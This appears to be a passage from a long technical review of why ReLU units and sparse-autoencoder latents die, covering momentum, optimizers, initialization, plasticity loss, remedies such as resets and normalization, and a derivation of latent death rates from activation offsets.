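The inputs to the first hidden layer are the training examples, which don't change, so the loss cannot revive a dead unit there. In deeper layers, the other units in the same layer still pass gradients back to earlier layers, and the resulting updates may change the dead unit's inputs.

Shin and Karniadakis call a unit tentatively dead if some change in its inputs could activate it, and permanently dead if none could. After the step of 0.15, the one-input unit has w = 0.2 and b = −0.2, so any input above 1 would activate it, and an earlier layer could revive it by producing larger values. After the step of 0.5, it has w = −0.5 and b = −0.9, so only an input below −1.8 would activate it. A ReLU can't produce a negative number, so if the input comes from another ReLU, no change in the earlier layers can revive the unit.

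A unit with several rectified inputs is permanently dead only if its bias and all its weights are zero or negative, because one positive weight is enough for some input to activate it. With 100 inputs and symmetric random weights and biases, the chance that a unit's weights and bias all start out negative is 1 in 2¹⁰¹. Most dead units in wide layers could therefore revive if earlier layers changed their inputs enough. Training doesn't favor such changes, because a dead unit has no effect on the loss. Any revival is a side effect of earlier layers changing to suit the active units.

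If a whole layer is dead, even this can't happen, because no gradient passes through the layer. Shin and Karniadakis prove that no dead unit anywhere in an ordinary layered network can then revive.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues measured how often dead units revived while ResNet-18 learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, over 99% of the units that died never revived. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, about 75% were still dead at the end of training. Revivals mostly followed cuts in the learning rate, and most revived units soon died again. The network used batch normalization, which cancels any shift or rescaling of a unit's pre-activations by earlier layers, and this may have made revival rarer.

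*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) states that ReLUs rarely stay dead throughout training. This seems to conflict with the results of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, but they counted units that were silent on the whole training set, while the 2021 paper's example shows recovery from silence on a batch. In that example, a single tanh unit feeds a single ReLU. While the ReLU is off, neither unit's weight changes, so only a different training example can turn it on again.

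### Momentum

With plain gradient descent, a unit's weights stop moving as soon as it is dead. With momentum, they keep going. Momentum replaces the current gradient g with a running average m:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

w ← w − ηm

Once the gradient is zero, the momentum m shrinks by the factor β at every step. The remaining steps add up to β/(1 − β) times the last step with a nonzero gradient, or nine times that step for the common setting β = 0.9.

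Suppose the one-input unit has reached w = 0.3 and b = −0.28, and is barely active at x = 1. The next step lowers both values by 0.05, to 0.25 and −0.33, and the unit is dead on the data. Plain gradient descent would leave w and b at these values, and an input above 1.32 could revive the unit. Momentum instead lowers both by a further 0.45, to −0.2 and −0.78, which makes the unit permanently dead if its input is rectified.

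*The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues, 2020) analyses how momentum can kill a single ReLU whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution. How often the unit activates depends only on b/‖w‖, the ratio of its bias to the norm of its weights. At a ratio of −4, it activates on about 1 in 30,000 inputs. Scaling w and b together doesn't change this ratio, so the dead settings form a cone in the space of possible weights and biases. A mirror-image cone contains the settings for which the unit is almost always active and therefore nearly linear. With a step size of 0.1, momentum above about 0.7 makes the parameters swing back and forth around the best solution, and a swing can carry the unit from the linear cone into the dead one.

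The risk is greatest when the target values vary little, because the best solution then lies close to the point where the two cones meet. In simulations with a target scale of 0.001, most starting points led to the best solution without momentum, but only a few small regions of starting points did with strong momentum. Arnekvist and colleagues also trained networks on four real datasets, where reducing the variance of the targets led to more dead units only with Adam, which uses momentum. Adam also rescales the steps, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of momentum.

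Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suspect that Adam's rescaling of its steps causes units to die. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, which becomes tiny if a unit receives almost no gradient for a long time. With the usual decay rates (0.9 for the average gradient and 0.999 for the average squared gradient), one isolated gradient after a long silence moves a weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total. This is true almost regardless of the gradient's size, as long as it is well above the small constant ε in the denominator. The weights of a rarely active unit can therefore move very far. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues expect a larger ε to prevent some deaths, but they did not test this.

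### Weight decay

Weight decay continues after the loss gradient has vanished, because it shrinks parameters whether or not the unit is active. If it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, it can't revive the unit, since the pre-activations keep their signs.

If decay applies to the weights but not to the bias, the pre-activations move towards b instead. A unit with a negative bias stays dead, and decay shrinks the positive weights that might have allowed it to revive. A unit with a positive bias eventually revives. For example, if w = −0.5, b = 0.1 and the inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, the unit is dead, but it becomes active once |w| falls below 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, this takes about 18,000 steps.

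Decay also affects units that are still alive. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that stronger penalties on the weights led to more dead units in ResNet-18. They attribute this to pre-activations being closer to zero, where noise can more easily push them below zero. They used this effect to remove units from networks by penalizing each unit's batch normalization scale but not its shift. As the scale shrinks, a unit with a negative shift outputs zero on more and more examples.

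### Units that are dead from the start

Random initial weights can make a unit dead before the first training step. Shin and Karniadakis give the example of learning |x| for x between −1 and 1, which two ReLUs can represent exactly as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A unit with weight w and bias b is dead on this range if b ≤ −|w|. If w and b come from the same normal distribution, this has probability 1/4, because the condition covers a quarter of the directions in which the point (w, b) can lie. At least one of the two units is therefore dead with probability 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%, in which case the network can't learn the function. Only one of five training runs with two units reached zero error, while all five runs with ten units did.

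Rister and Rubin extend the geometry to whole layers. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a plane, and a layer outputs only zeros where these sides overlap for all its units. This overlap is the layer's dead set. In a layer without biases that has as many units as inputs, the dead set is a cone with its tip at the origin. If two units have the weights (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), the dead set is the wedge between the lines x₂ = x₁/2 and x₂ = 2x₁ in the positive quadrant. The input (1, 1) lies inside it and gives pre-activations of −0.5 and −0.5, so the next layer receives only zeros. The input (1, 0) lies outside and activates the second unit. If all four weights were negative, the dead set would contain every rectified input, and the layer would output only zeros whatever it received from the layer below.

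### Networks that are dead from the start

One layer that outputs zero for every input makes the whole network a constant function, unless connections skip over it. For k hidden layers of N units each, with symmetric random weights and biases, Rister and Rubin prove that

(1 − 2^(−N))^k ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−N² − N))^(k − 1)

The lower bound is the probability that a single given input gets through all k layers. The upper bound counts only deaths caused by a layer whose N² + N weights and biases are all negative. The gap between the bounds is large for narrow networks. With nine layers of two units, the chance of being alive is between 8% and 88%. In simulations, the true probability approached the lower bound as networks became deeper and wider, probably because deep layers tend to let through either all of the data or none of it.

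The original theorem comes from Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*. It covers what happens as a network grows:

- If the width stays fixed and the depth increases without limit, the probability that the network is dead from the start approaches 1.
- If the depth stays fixed and the width increases without limit, that probability approaches 0.

The first result holds because every additional layer has at least some fixed chance of being completely dead, and a network can't escape that chance forever. For networks with a single input and no biases, Lu and colleagues also derive tighter bounds. Their formulas and simulations give these probabilities of death for a 10-layer network, which has nine hidden layers:

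| Units per layer | Lower bound | Upper bound | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 92% | about 88% |
| 3 | 51% | 70% | about 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 25% | over 10% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.9% | under 1% |

The width needed to make a dead network unlikely grows very slowly with depth. According to a formula in the same paper, log₂(L/δ) units per layer are enough to keep the risk below δ in a network of L layers. For 100 layers and a risk of 1%, that is 14 units. Networks with hundreds of units per layer therefore have practically no risk of being dead as a whole, although many of their individual units may be.

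Lu and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with 10 layers of two units each to reproduce |x|. Of these, 93.6% ended up as constant functions and only 2.2% learned the function correctly. About 88% were dead from the start, and another 5.6% died during training, which is almost half of those that began alive. Lu and colleagues prove that no gradient-based optimizer can rescue a network that is dead from the start. The optimizer can only adjust the output bias to the best constant, which for squared error is the average of the target values.

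### Slow learning in rarely active units

A unit doesn't have to be completely silent to have trouble learning. Douglas and Yu analysed a single ReLU with normally distributed inputs, trained to match a target that is a linear function of those inputs. Close to the solution, the average error in the weights shrinks at each step by the factor

1 − η · P(z > 0)

in all but three of the directions in which the weights and bias can vary. The reason is that only examples that activate the unit can correct it. With η = 0.01, a unit that is active half the time needs about 140 steps to halve its error. At an activation frequency of 5%, it needs about 1,400, and at 0.1% about 69,000. A dead unit is the limiting case, in which the factor is 1 and the error never shrinks.

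Increasing the learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because the error in the other directions responds more strongly to each step and would start to grow. Simulations of a unit with 11 parameters, at activation frequencies from 80% down to 5%, agreed closely with the formula. The exact ReLU update behaved similarly near the solution, but started even more slowly at low frequencies.

Douglas and Yu conclude that the problem with "dying" ReLUs is slow convergence, which can occur however the weights are initialized. This is compatible with the theorems of Lu and colleagues, which concern networks that don't respond to any input, whereas Douglas and Yu's formula describes units that still fire occasionally. Douglas and Yu's evidence from full networks is mixed. In VGG-9, one of the convolutional networks they trained on CIFAR-10, the activation frequencies of the less active layers tended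 to settle more slowly, but the pattern was less clear in the deeper VGG-16. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent and a fixed input distribution, but the distribution of a hidden layer's inputs changes as the layers below it learn.

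## Whether dead units do harm, and the remedies tried

A dead unit uses memory and computation but adds nothing to a network's output. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One view is that dead units waste capacity and block learning, so a network that keeps accumulating them will eventually stop improving. Another, which follows from Glorot and colleagues' argument about gradients, is that the active units carry enough of the training signal for the network to do without the dead ones. Most of the evidence of harm comes from networks whose data or targets keep changing.

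### Leaky rectifiers in speech recognition

Maas and colleagues tested the effect of the blocked gradient by replacing the ReLU with a leaky rectifier, which outputs 0.01z instead of zero when z is negative, so a unit that is never active can still recover. On their telephone speech task, the word error rates were:

| Hidden layers | Tanh | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.7% | 25.7% | 25.6% |
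| 3 | 26.4% | 24.4% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 23.6% | 23.7% |

The ReLU and leaky ReLU networks differed by only 0.1 points at every depth, and both beat tanh by at least 2 points. The leaky networks converged slightly faster. Maas and colleagues conclude that the ReLU's zero gradient does not harm training.

That is convincing for zeros on individual examples, but the experiment is weaker evidence about dead units because there were probably few of them (at most about one in eight in the last hidden layer). The layers were also wide, the data were plentiful and the task never changed, so the networks had little need to revive unused units. But their capacity was limited, since even the largest underfit the training data. If many units had been dead, reviving them should have helped.

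Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues, in *On Rectified Linear Units for Speech Processing*, trained deeper networks, with up to 12 hidden layers of 2,560 units each. After training, about 80% of the units output zero on average. The word error rate still fell from 16.0% with one hidden layer to 10.9% with eight, and was 11.1% with twelve. Sigmoid networks with eight or more layers got stuck during training. A deep network can therefore learn even when most of its units output zero on any one example, provided that different examples activate different units.

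A larger leak can still help on other tasks, as it did in Xu and colleagues' comparison on small image datasets.

### Dead neurons in language models

Some large language models have many dead units. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for MLP units that never activated when the OPT models processed over 20 million tokens of text and code. These models are ReLU transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units were dead.

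The dead units were all in the first half of each network. Larger models had more dead units, and their live units were active less often. The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no dead units. Unlike the other models, it applies layer normalization (rescaling each token's vector to a standard mean and spread) after its attention and MLP layers.

A model can therefore perform well with a large share of dead units, but this doesn't show that they are harmless. Showing that would require comparing it with a second 66-billion-parameter model in which those units stayed alive, and nobody trained one.

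Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers mostly detect words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so a large model can have a unit for each. The largest model has 5,351 units that respond to particular tokens, such as the different forms of "weather". Some seemingly dead units may detect patterns too rare to occur in the sample. A unit that fires at random, on average once in 20 million tokens, has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, but it would fire about 9,000 times during training on OPT's 180 billion tokens. The 70% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of units that can no longer learn.

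Many later language models use GELU or SwiGLU, which rarely output exact zeros, so this count doesn't apply to them. Researchers can still look for units with very small outputs.

### Dormant units in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Many agents train on targets that they compute from their own current estimates, so the targets move as the agent learns. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what this does to hidden units. They gave each unit a score:

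s = (average size of the unit's output) / (average of that quantity over the layer)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. A ReLU unit that is dormant at τ = 0 is dead on the sample. A higher threshold also includes units that are rarely active. If the average output in a layer is 0.5, a unit that outputs 2 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest scores 0.04, so it counts as dormant at τ = 0.1 even though it may be a useful detector.

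Sokar and colleagues trained DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on Atari games and found that the share of units with a score of zero rose throughout training. It rose faster when they made more updates for each step of play. Two experiments point to moving targets as the main cause:

- They trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle.
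- They trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games. The number of dormant units still rose, so newly collected data can't be the main cause. With fixed random targets, it fell.

Removing the dormant units during training did not affect the agents' scores, so the networks were not using them. Sokar and colleagues also took a network with many dormant units and trained it to imitate a better agent. Its performance got worse over time, while a freshly initialized network kept improving. The old network had clearly lost some ability to learn, but it differed from the new one in all its weights, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the dormant units.

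ReDo, a remedy for dormant units, periodically gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Across 17 Atari games, agents with ReDo scored higher than agents with weight decay or with regular resets of a whole layer. Resetting randomly chosen units, rather than dormant ones, made performance collapse.

ReDo helped less in simulated robots, where it preserved performance without improving it. Sokar and colleagues suspected that these networks had more capacity than they needed. When they halved the width of the network for one robot, ReDo raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472, but the reported variation, 953 without ReDo and 648 with it, was too large to confirm their explanation.

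### Networks that stop learning new tasks

The ability to keep learning from new data is called plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested it by giving a network thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two classes of ImageNet photographs apart, with 600 training images per class. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network did little or no better than a linear network.

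In a second test, an 18-layer residual network learned to classify CIFAR-100 photographs, starting with five classes and adding five at a time. After 40 classes, it fell behind networks trained from scratch, and it ended 5% less accurate. Meanwhile, the number of units active less than 1% of the time increased rapidly.

The most extreme case was a simulated ant-like robot, whose performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the environment stayed the same. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most of its units became dormant during the experiment.

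Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, had already counted dead units in a simpler experiment. They used 800 versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels rearranged in a different way, and a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead by the end. The table compares several methods with ordinary training:

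| Method | Dead units | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty on the weights | More | Less |
| L2 penalty plus small random changes to the weights | Fewer | Very little |
| Dropout | About the same | More |
| Online normalization | Fewer at first, more later | Less at first, more later |
| Resetting little-used units | Almost none | None |

The results for the last two methods fit the idea that dead units cause the loss of plasticity, but the results for the L2 penalty and dropout don't. The L2 penalty helped the network keep learning even though it increased the number of dead units, and dropout made learning worse without a matching rise in that number.

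Networks can also lose plasticity when their activation function has no flat region. On a small regression problem, Dohare and colleagues found this loss with six activation functions, including leaky ReLU.

Both papers mostly used abrupt changes of task. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that the problem is less serious when tasks change gradually. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) observed plasticity loss even without changing tasks, in language models trained on a stationary stream of data. The loss began later in a model with 27 million parameters than in one with 5 million. Both models are far smaller than OPT, so the result gives little indication of when the problem would appear in a model of practical size.

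### Cause or symptom

Several researchers have looked for a single cause of plasticity loss without finding one. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested candidates such as the size of the weights and the number of saturated units, which for ReLUs means units stuck at zero. For each candidate, the paper constructed one set of learning problems in which the quantity rose with plasticity and another in which it fell as plasticity rose. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks lose plasticity because they lose directions in which the loss surface curves, and that earlier explanations fail in some settings.

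*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a network made up mainly of dead or dormant units can't be trained, so dead units can still be a sufficient cause of plasticity loss. It also describes units that become effectively linear after a change of task. *SingularClip* (2026) lists three mechanisms: dormant units, a decay in the effective learning rate, and optimizers that keep using gradient averages from earlier tasks.

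A count of live units may be of little use on its own, as the Atari agents in Norton's *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) show. The first layers of these agents kept their random initial weights, and only the later layers learned. In Norton's earlier work, Pong agents had reached expert scores with only 3 to 8 of the 64 units in the first trained layer alive, but they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with trained early layers to reach an average score of zero.

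Norton then subtracted the average Pong screen from every screen. This removed most of the constant offset in the layer's inputs, and the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63. The agents reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, which none had managed in 50 million steps on the original screens. The extra live units may explain the faster learning, but centring the inputs also makes learning easier for units that were already alive.

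In Breakout, the same change left more units alive but did not clearly improve scores. Dividing the layer's learning rate by 49 kept 36 to 46 units alive, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate, but scores fell. Norton cautions that a smaller learning rate may itself slow learning. Most of the comparisons also used only one run per setting, with small networks and only three games.

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, changed activity more directly. They add an offset β to each unit's pre-activation and adjust it after every batch:

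β ← β + 0.001 if the unit is active too rarely

β ← β − 0.001 if it is active too often

The adjustment doesn't use the gradient, so it works on dead units too. In the growing CIFAR-100 test, keeping every activation frequency between 5% and 95% gave higher accuracy than retraining from scratch at each stage. Keeping the frequencies close to 50% raised accuracy further.

This is the best evidence that activity itself matters, because the method changes activity without resetting any weights. The 5% floor already rules out dead units, so the extra gain from a 50% target must have another source. Robine and colleagues point out that a unit that is almost always on is nearly linear and so adds little. They chose 50% because it maximizes the information in a unit's on/off state, which is 1 bit per input at that frequency and about 0.08 bits at 1%. The advantage of a 50% target is hard to reconcile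 with the 2011 case for sparse codes, at least for networks that must keep learning.

### Remedies that change the gradient

Leaky and smooth activation functions let some gradient through when a unit is off, but often very little. At z = −3, GELU has a slope of about −0.012, similar in size to the leaky rectifier's 0.01. At z = −5, the slope is only about −0.000007, so a GELU unit with an input far below zero is almost as stuck as a dead ReLU. Softplus has a positive slope everywhere, but it did worse than the ReLU in Glorot and colleagues' tests without pre-training.

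Sokar and colleagues found that leaky ReLUs only slightly reduced the number of dormant units in their agents. This may be partly because of how they counted dormant units. A leaky unit whose pre-activation is always negative produces very small outputs, so it can count as dormant even while it is still learning.

In the growing CIFAR-100 test, Robine and colleagues found that ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU all lost plasticity, and that ReLU did worst. Holding activation frequencies near 50% helped all three, and ReLU and leaky ReLU then did best, at about the same level. The choice of function therefore seems to matter less once something else keeps the units in use.

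A lower learning rate makes it less likely that an update will push a unit below zero on every example, though the slope for negative inputs is still zero. Zeiler and colleagues typically used a learning rate ten times smaller for ReLUs than for sigmoid units. When Sokar and colleagues divided the learning rate by four in agents that made many updates, fewer units became dormant and scores improved, but the share of dormant units remained high.

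### Remedies that change the pre-activation

A positive initial bias raises every pre-activation. If the pre-activations follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, a bias of 0.5s increases the share of active units from 50% to 69%. A bias of 2s increases it to 98%, which makes the layer almost linear. An update must also lower a unit's pre-activations further to switch it off, but training can later lower the bias itself. Zeiler and colleagues started all biases at zero and still trained 12 hidden layers, so a positive bias is not essential.

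Asymmetric initialization makes positive weights more likely than negative ones. With symmetric weights, a unit with two rectified inputs and no bias has a 25% chance of being dead from the start and a 25% chance of being on for every nonzero input. If each weight is positive with probability 0.8, the chance of being dead falls to 4%, but the chance of always being on rises to 64%. The method is most useful in narrow networks, where units are most likely to start out dead.

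If the biases are zero, the scale of the initial weights does not affect which units start out dead, because rescaling the weights leaves the sign of every pre-activation unchanged. The scale can affect which units die later, because it determines how large the pre-activations are. In a layer with n inputs, the average squared pre-activation is n times the variance of the weights times the average squared input. A ReLU halves the average squared value, so a weight variance of 2/n keeps it constant from layer to layer. With a variance of 1/n, it halves at every layer, and after ten layers a typical pre-activation is 1/32 of its original size. A small change in a bias can then turn a unit off for every input.

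Batch normalization centres each unit's pre-activations on zero throughout training, so some must be positive unless they are all equal. The learned scale and shift that usually follow can still leave a unit inactive on almost every example, which may have happened in Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network. When Robine and colleagues removed the learned scale and shift and added an L2 penalty, activation frequencies stayed near 50% on the sequence of ImageNet tasks.

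Where normalization is applied can also matter. In one of Norton's image classifiers, layer normalization just before the ReLU kept 250 of 256 units alive, compared with 7 without it. Normalizing the inputs to the layer instead helped at only one of the two bias settings.

Another option is to pull the weights towards their initial values, as in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023). This can revive a unit that was active at the start, which weight decay cannot do if it shrinks the weights and bias equally. Of the existing methods that Robine and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100, it had the highest accuracy, though some units still became inactive on the ImageNet tasks.

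### Resetting inactive units

A reset gives a unit new incoming weights so that some inputs can activate it again. Setting its outgoing weights to zero keeps the new unit from disturbing what the network has learned. The incoming weights get no gradient at first, because the unit has no effect on the loss. But training can update the outgoing weights immediately, and once they differ from zero, the incoming weights receive a gradient too. Researchers use related methods to revive dead latents in sparse autoencoders.

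Continual backpropagation, the method Dohare and colleagues developed, resets a few units at a time throughout training. It ranks them by a running average of

|h| · Σ|outgoing weights|

A dead unit's score falls towards zero, so it is among the first units the algorithm replaces. A new unit also scores zero because its outgoing weights are zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the CIFAR-100 test, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the 512-unit last layer every 200 updates. The network had almost no dead units and performed about as well as networks trained from scratch.

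ReDo did much worse when Robine and colleagues tried it on the same kind of test. At the end, 62.3% of the network's units were dormant, compared with 50.0% in a network with no remedy, and its accuracy was also lower. The rule for choosing which units to reset is probably not the whole explanation, since Sokar and colleagues had found that ReDo's rule and continual backpropagation's gave similar results on Atari. A reset unit returns to the same training process that made it inactive and can become inactive again.

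## Why dictionary latents die

Dead latents can take up most of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If 70% of its latents are dead, a dictionary of 32,000 can represent at most 9,600 concepts. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same design and settings on the activations of different models. Almost no latents were dead for the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Because the SAEs were set up the same way, the difference must come from the activations. Dictionary size, sparsity and training settings also affect how many latents die.

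### Why sparse autoencoders are more exposed

Like any dead ReLU, a latent that outputs zero on every input gets no gradient for its incoming or outgoing weights. The same is true of a latent whose positive pre-activations never rank in the top k, because TopK replaces them with zero. In a deep network, changes in earlier layers might revive a dead unit, but this can't happen in an SAE because it has one hidden layer and its inputs come from a model whose weights stay fixed.

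Apart from the effect of leftover momentum, the latent can then switch on only if the bias that all latents share shifts its pre-activation or, in a TopK SAE, if the latents that outrank it become less active.

SAE training also favours having few active latents. With an L1 penalty, the derivative of the loss with respect to an active latent's value fᵢ is

∂L/∂fᵢ = λ − 2dᵢ · (x − x̂)

where dᵢ is the latent's dictionary direction. Gradient descent lowers fᵢ unless adding more of dᵢ would reduce the squared error by more than λ per unit. The penalty pushes every active latent down equally hard, however weak its activation is, and nothing pushes an inactive latent up.

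*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) measures how dictionary size and L0 affect the share of latents that die in TopK SAEs. The table gives this share for the residual stream, the running total that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| L0 | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
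| 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| 128 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% |

Larger dictionaries have more dead latents and a higher L0 reduces the number, but the two effects don't cancel out. From the top left of the table to the bottom right, the average activation frequency stays at about 0.2%, while the share of dead latents falls from 27.0% to 0.44%. Larger dictionaries still have more live latents. At an L0 of 32, quadrupling the dictionary size raises the number from about 12,000 to about 25,300.

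*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, also found that the share of dead latents falls as k rises. In a dictionary of 9,216 latents, 29.4% were dead at k = 64, 14.1% at k = 128 and 4.1% at k = 256. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) found the opposite in TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on the small language model Pythia-70M, where the dead share rose from 2.3% at k = 16 to 13.9% at k = 32.

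### What counts as dead

Some researchers count a latent as dead if it never fires on a fixed sample, and others if it hasn't fired during a recent stretch of training. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out examples for their final counts, after finding that death rates level off at about that sample size. *Explanations that Transfer* counts a latent as dead only if it never fires on any of the training corpus or the training queries.

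During training, a moving window of recent data shows which latents need reviving. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a latent as dead if the SAE selected it for none of the last 10 million activations. At most 3 of the 16,384 latents in any of its SAEs met that definition at the recorded checkpoints. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the last pass through the training data instead. It found dead latents only at its smallest k, 16, and all of them had revived by the end of training.

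Simon and colleagues' training window is much shorter, at 256,000 examples, so it is more likely to include latents that are only rare.

The latents in *SynthSAEBench* that fire too rarely to show up in a million samples are hard to classify. They were most common at an L0 of 15. They are not dead if "dead" means permanently silent, and they occasionally get a gradient. They might detect very rare features, but the artificial data make that unlikely. The data contain 16,384 known features, and even the rarest should occur in about one sample in 2,000, or 500 times in a million. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so there were more than enough features for every latent to learn one.

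*SynthSAEBench* concludes that training had settled into poor local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. In a language model, where nobody has a list of the true features, a latent that fires this rarely could still usefully detect an uncommon phrase.

### The constant part of the pre-activation

Simon and colleagues found that many latents are dead before training starts. At that point the biases are zero, so a latent's pre-activation is w · x. If μ is the average activation vector, this splits into two parts:

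z = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input, while the second, the signal, varies. If the shift is much larger than the signal, the latent's state hardly depends on the input.

Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large dimension shifts a latent's input by +10, and a weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10. The other dimensions contribute a signal with a standard deviation of about 1, so a latent with the positive weight is on for every input and one with the negative weight is on for none.

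Simon and colleagues measure the size of the offset with a ratio they call outlier severity:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension, and the bars denote a vector's length. The outliers are dimensions with a large mean and little variation, not single tokens with unusually large activations.

### Deriving the death rate

Each latent's encoder weights start as a random unit vector in d dimensions. The dot product of such a vector with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents, and each latent's signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across inputs.

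A latent with a shift of −t is on whenever its signal exceeds t. Among N inputs, the expected number that switch it on is

N · (1 − Φ(t√d / ‖σ‖))

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. This number falls to 1 when t is C standard deviations of the signal, with

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. A latent counts as dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, because fewer than one input is then expected to switch it on. Dividing this limit by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

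P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels, so the formula applies equally to narrow and wide models. The sample size makes little difference. At γ = 8, the predicted death rate is 32% for 10,000 inputs, 30% for 100,000 and 28% for a million.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the k largest of n pre-activations at least once. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that nearly the same k latents rank highest on every input. A latent then has to exceed roughly the shift that only k of the n latents surpass. This is t_k standard deviations above zero, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Replacing zero with this higher threshold gives

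P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This figure includes the latents that are dead under ReLU. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 8, C/γ is 0.53, so the formulas give Φ(−0.53), or about 30%, for ReLU and Φ(1.89), or about 97%, for TopK. At γ = 15, the ReLU figure rises to about 39%.

### From code A to code B

Positive shifts are as likely as negative ones, so an offset produces as many always-on latents as dead ones. The next table shows the formulas' results for a range of γ values, along with the standard deviation of the activation frequencies, which Maas and colleagues used to measure dispersion. The last column applies to a TopK SAE with k = 64 and 8,192 latents, and the others to a ReLU encoder without TopK.

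| γ | Never on | Always on | Depends on the input | Standard deviation of activation frequencies | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | – |
| 1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 0.29 | – |
| 3 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 84.4% | 0.42 | 84% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 40.6% | 0.47 | 97% |
| 15 | 38.8% | 38.8% | 22.4% | 0.48 | 98% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 99.2% |

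The TopK column starts at γ = 3 because the approximation is poor below that.

The ReLU encoder outputs 50% zeros in every row. With no offset, each latent is on for half of the inputs, as in code A of the earlier four-unit example. As γ grows, half of the latents end up on for every input and the other half for none, as in code B. The standard deviation of the latents' firing rates rises from code A's 0 towards code B's 0.5, while the average sparsity stays at 50%.

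The offset that a rectified layer produces is modest. If z is a standard normal variable, max(0, z) has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a mean square of ½. Its standard deviation is therefore √(½ − 1/(2π)), or 0.584. For a whole layer of such units,

γ = 0.399 / 0.584 ≈ 0.68

An SAE trained on these activations would start with fewer than one latent in a billion dead by ReLU. A second wide layer with random weights and no biases raises γ to about 0.99, and further layers raise it more. The same build-up left each unit in Balduzzi and colleagues' networks either always on or always off by layer 50.

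In the models with the highest death rates, such as AlphaFold3 and the protein model ESM3, a few dimensions have large, nearly constant values on every token, which makes γ much higher.

### How well γ predicts death

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations with a chosen γ. The death rate rose with γ every time, and the ReLU formula matched the counts closely. The results were the same whether they changed γ through the average or the variation, which supports using a ratio.

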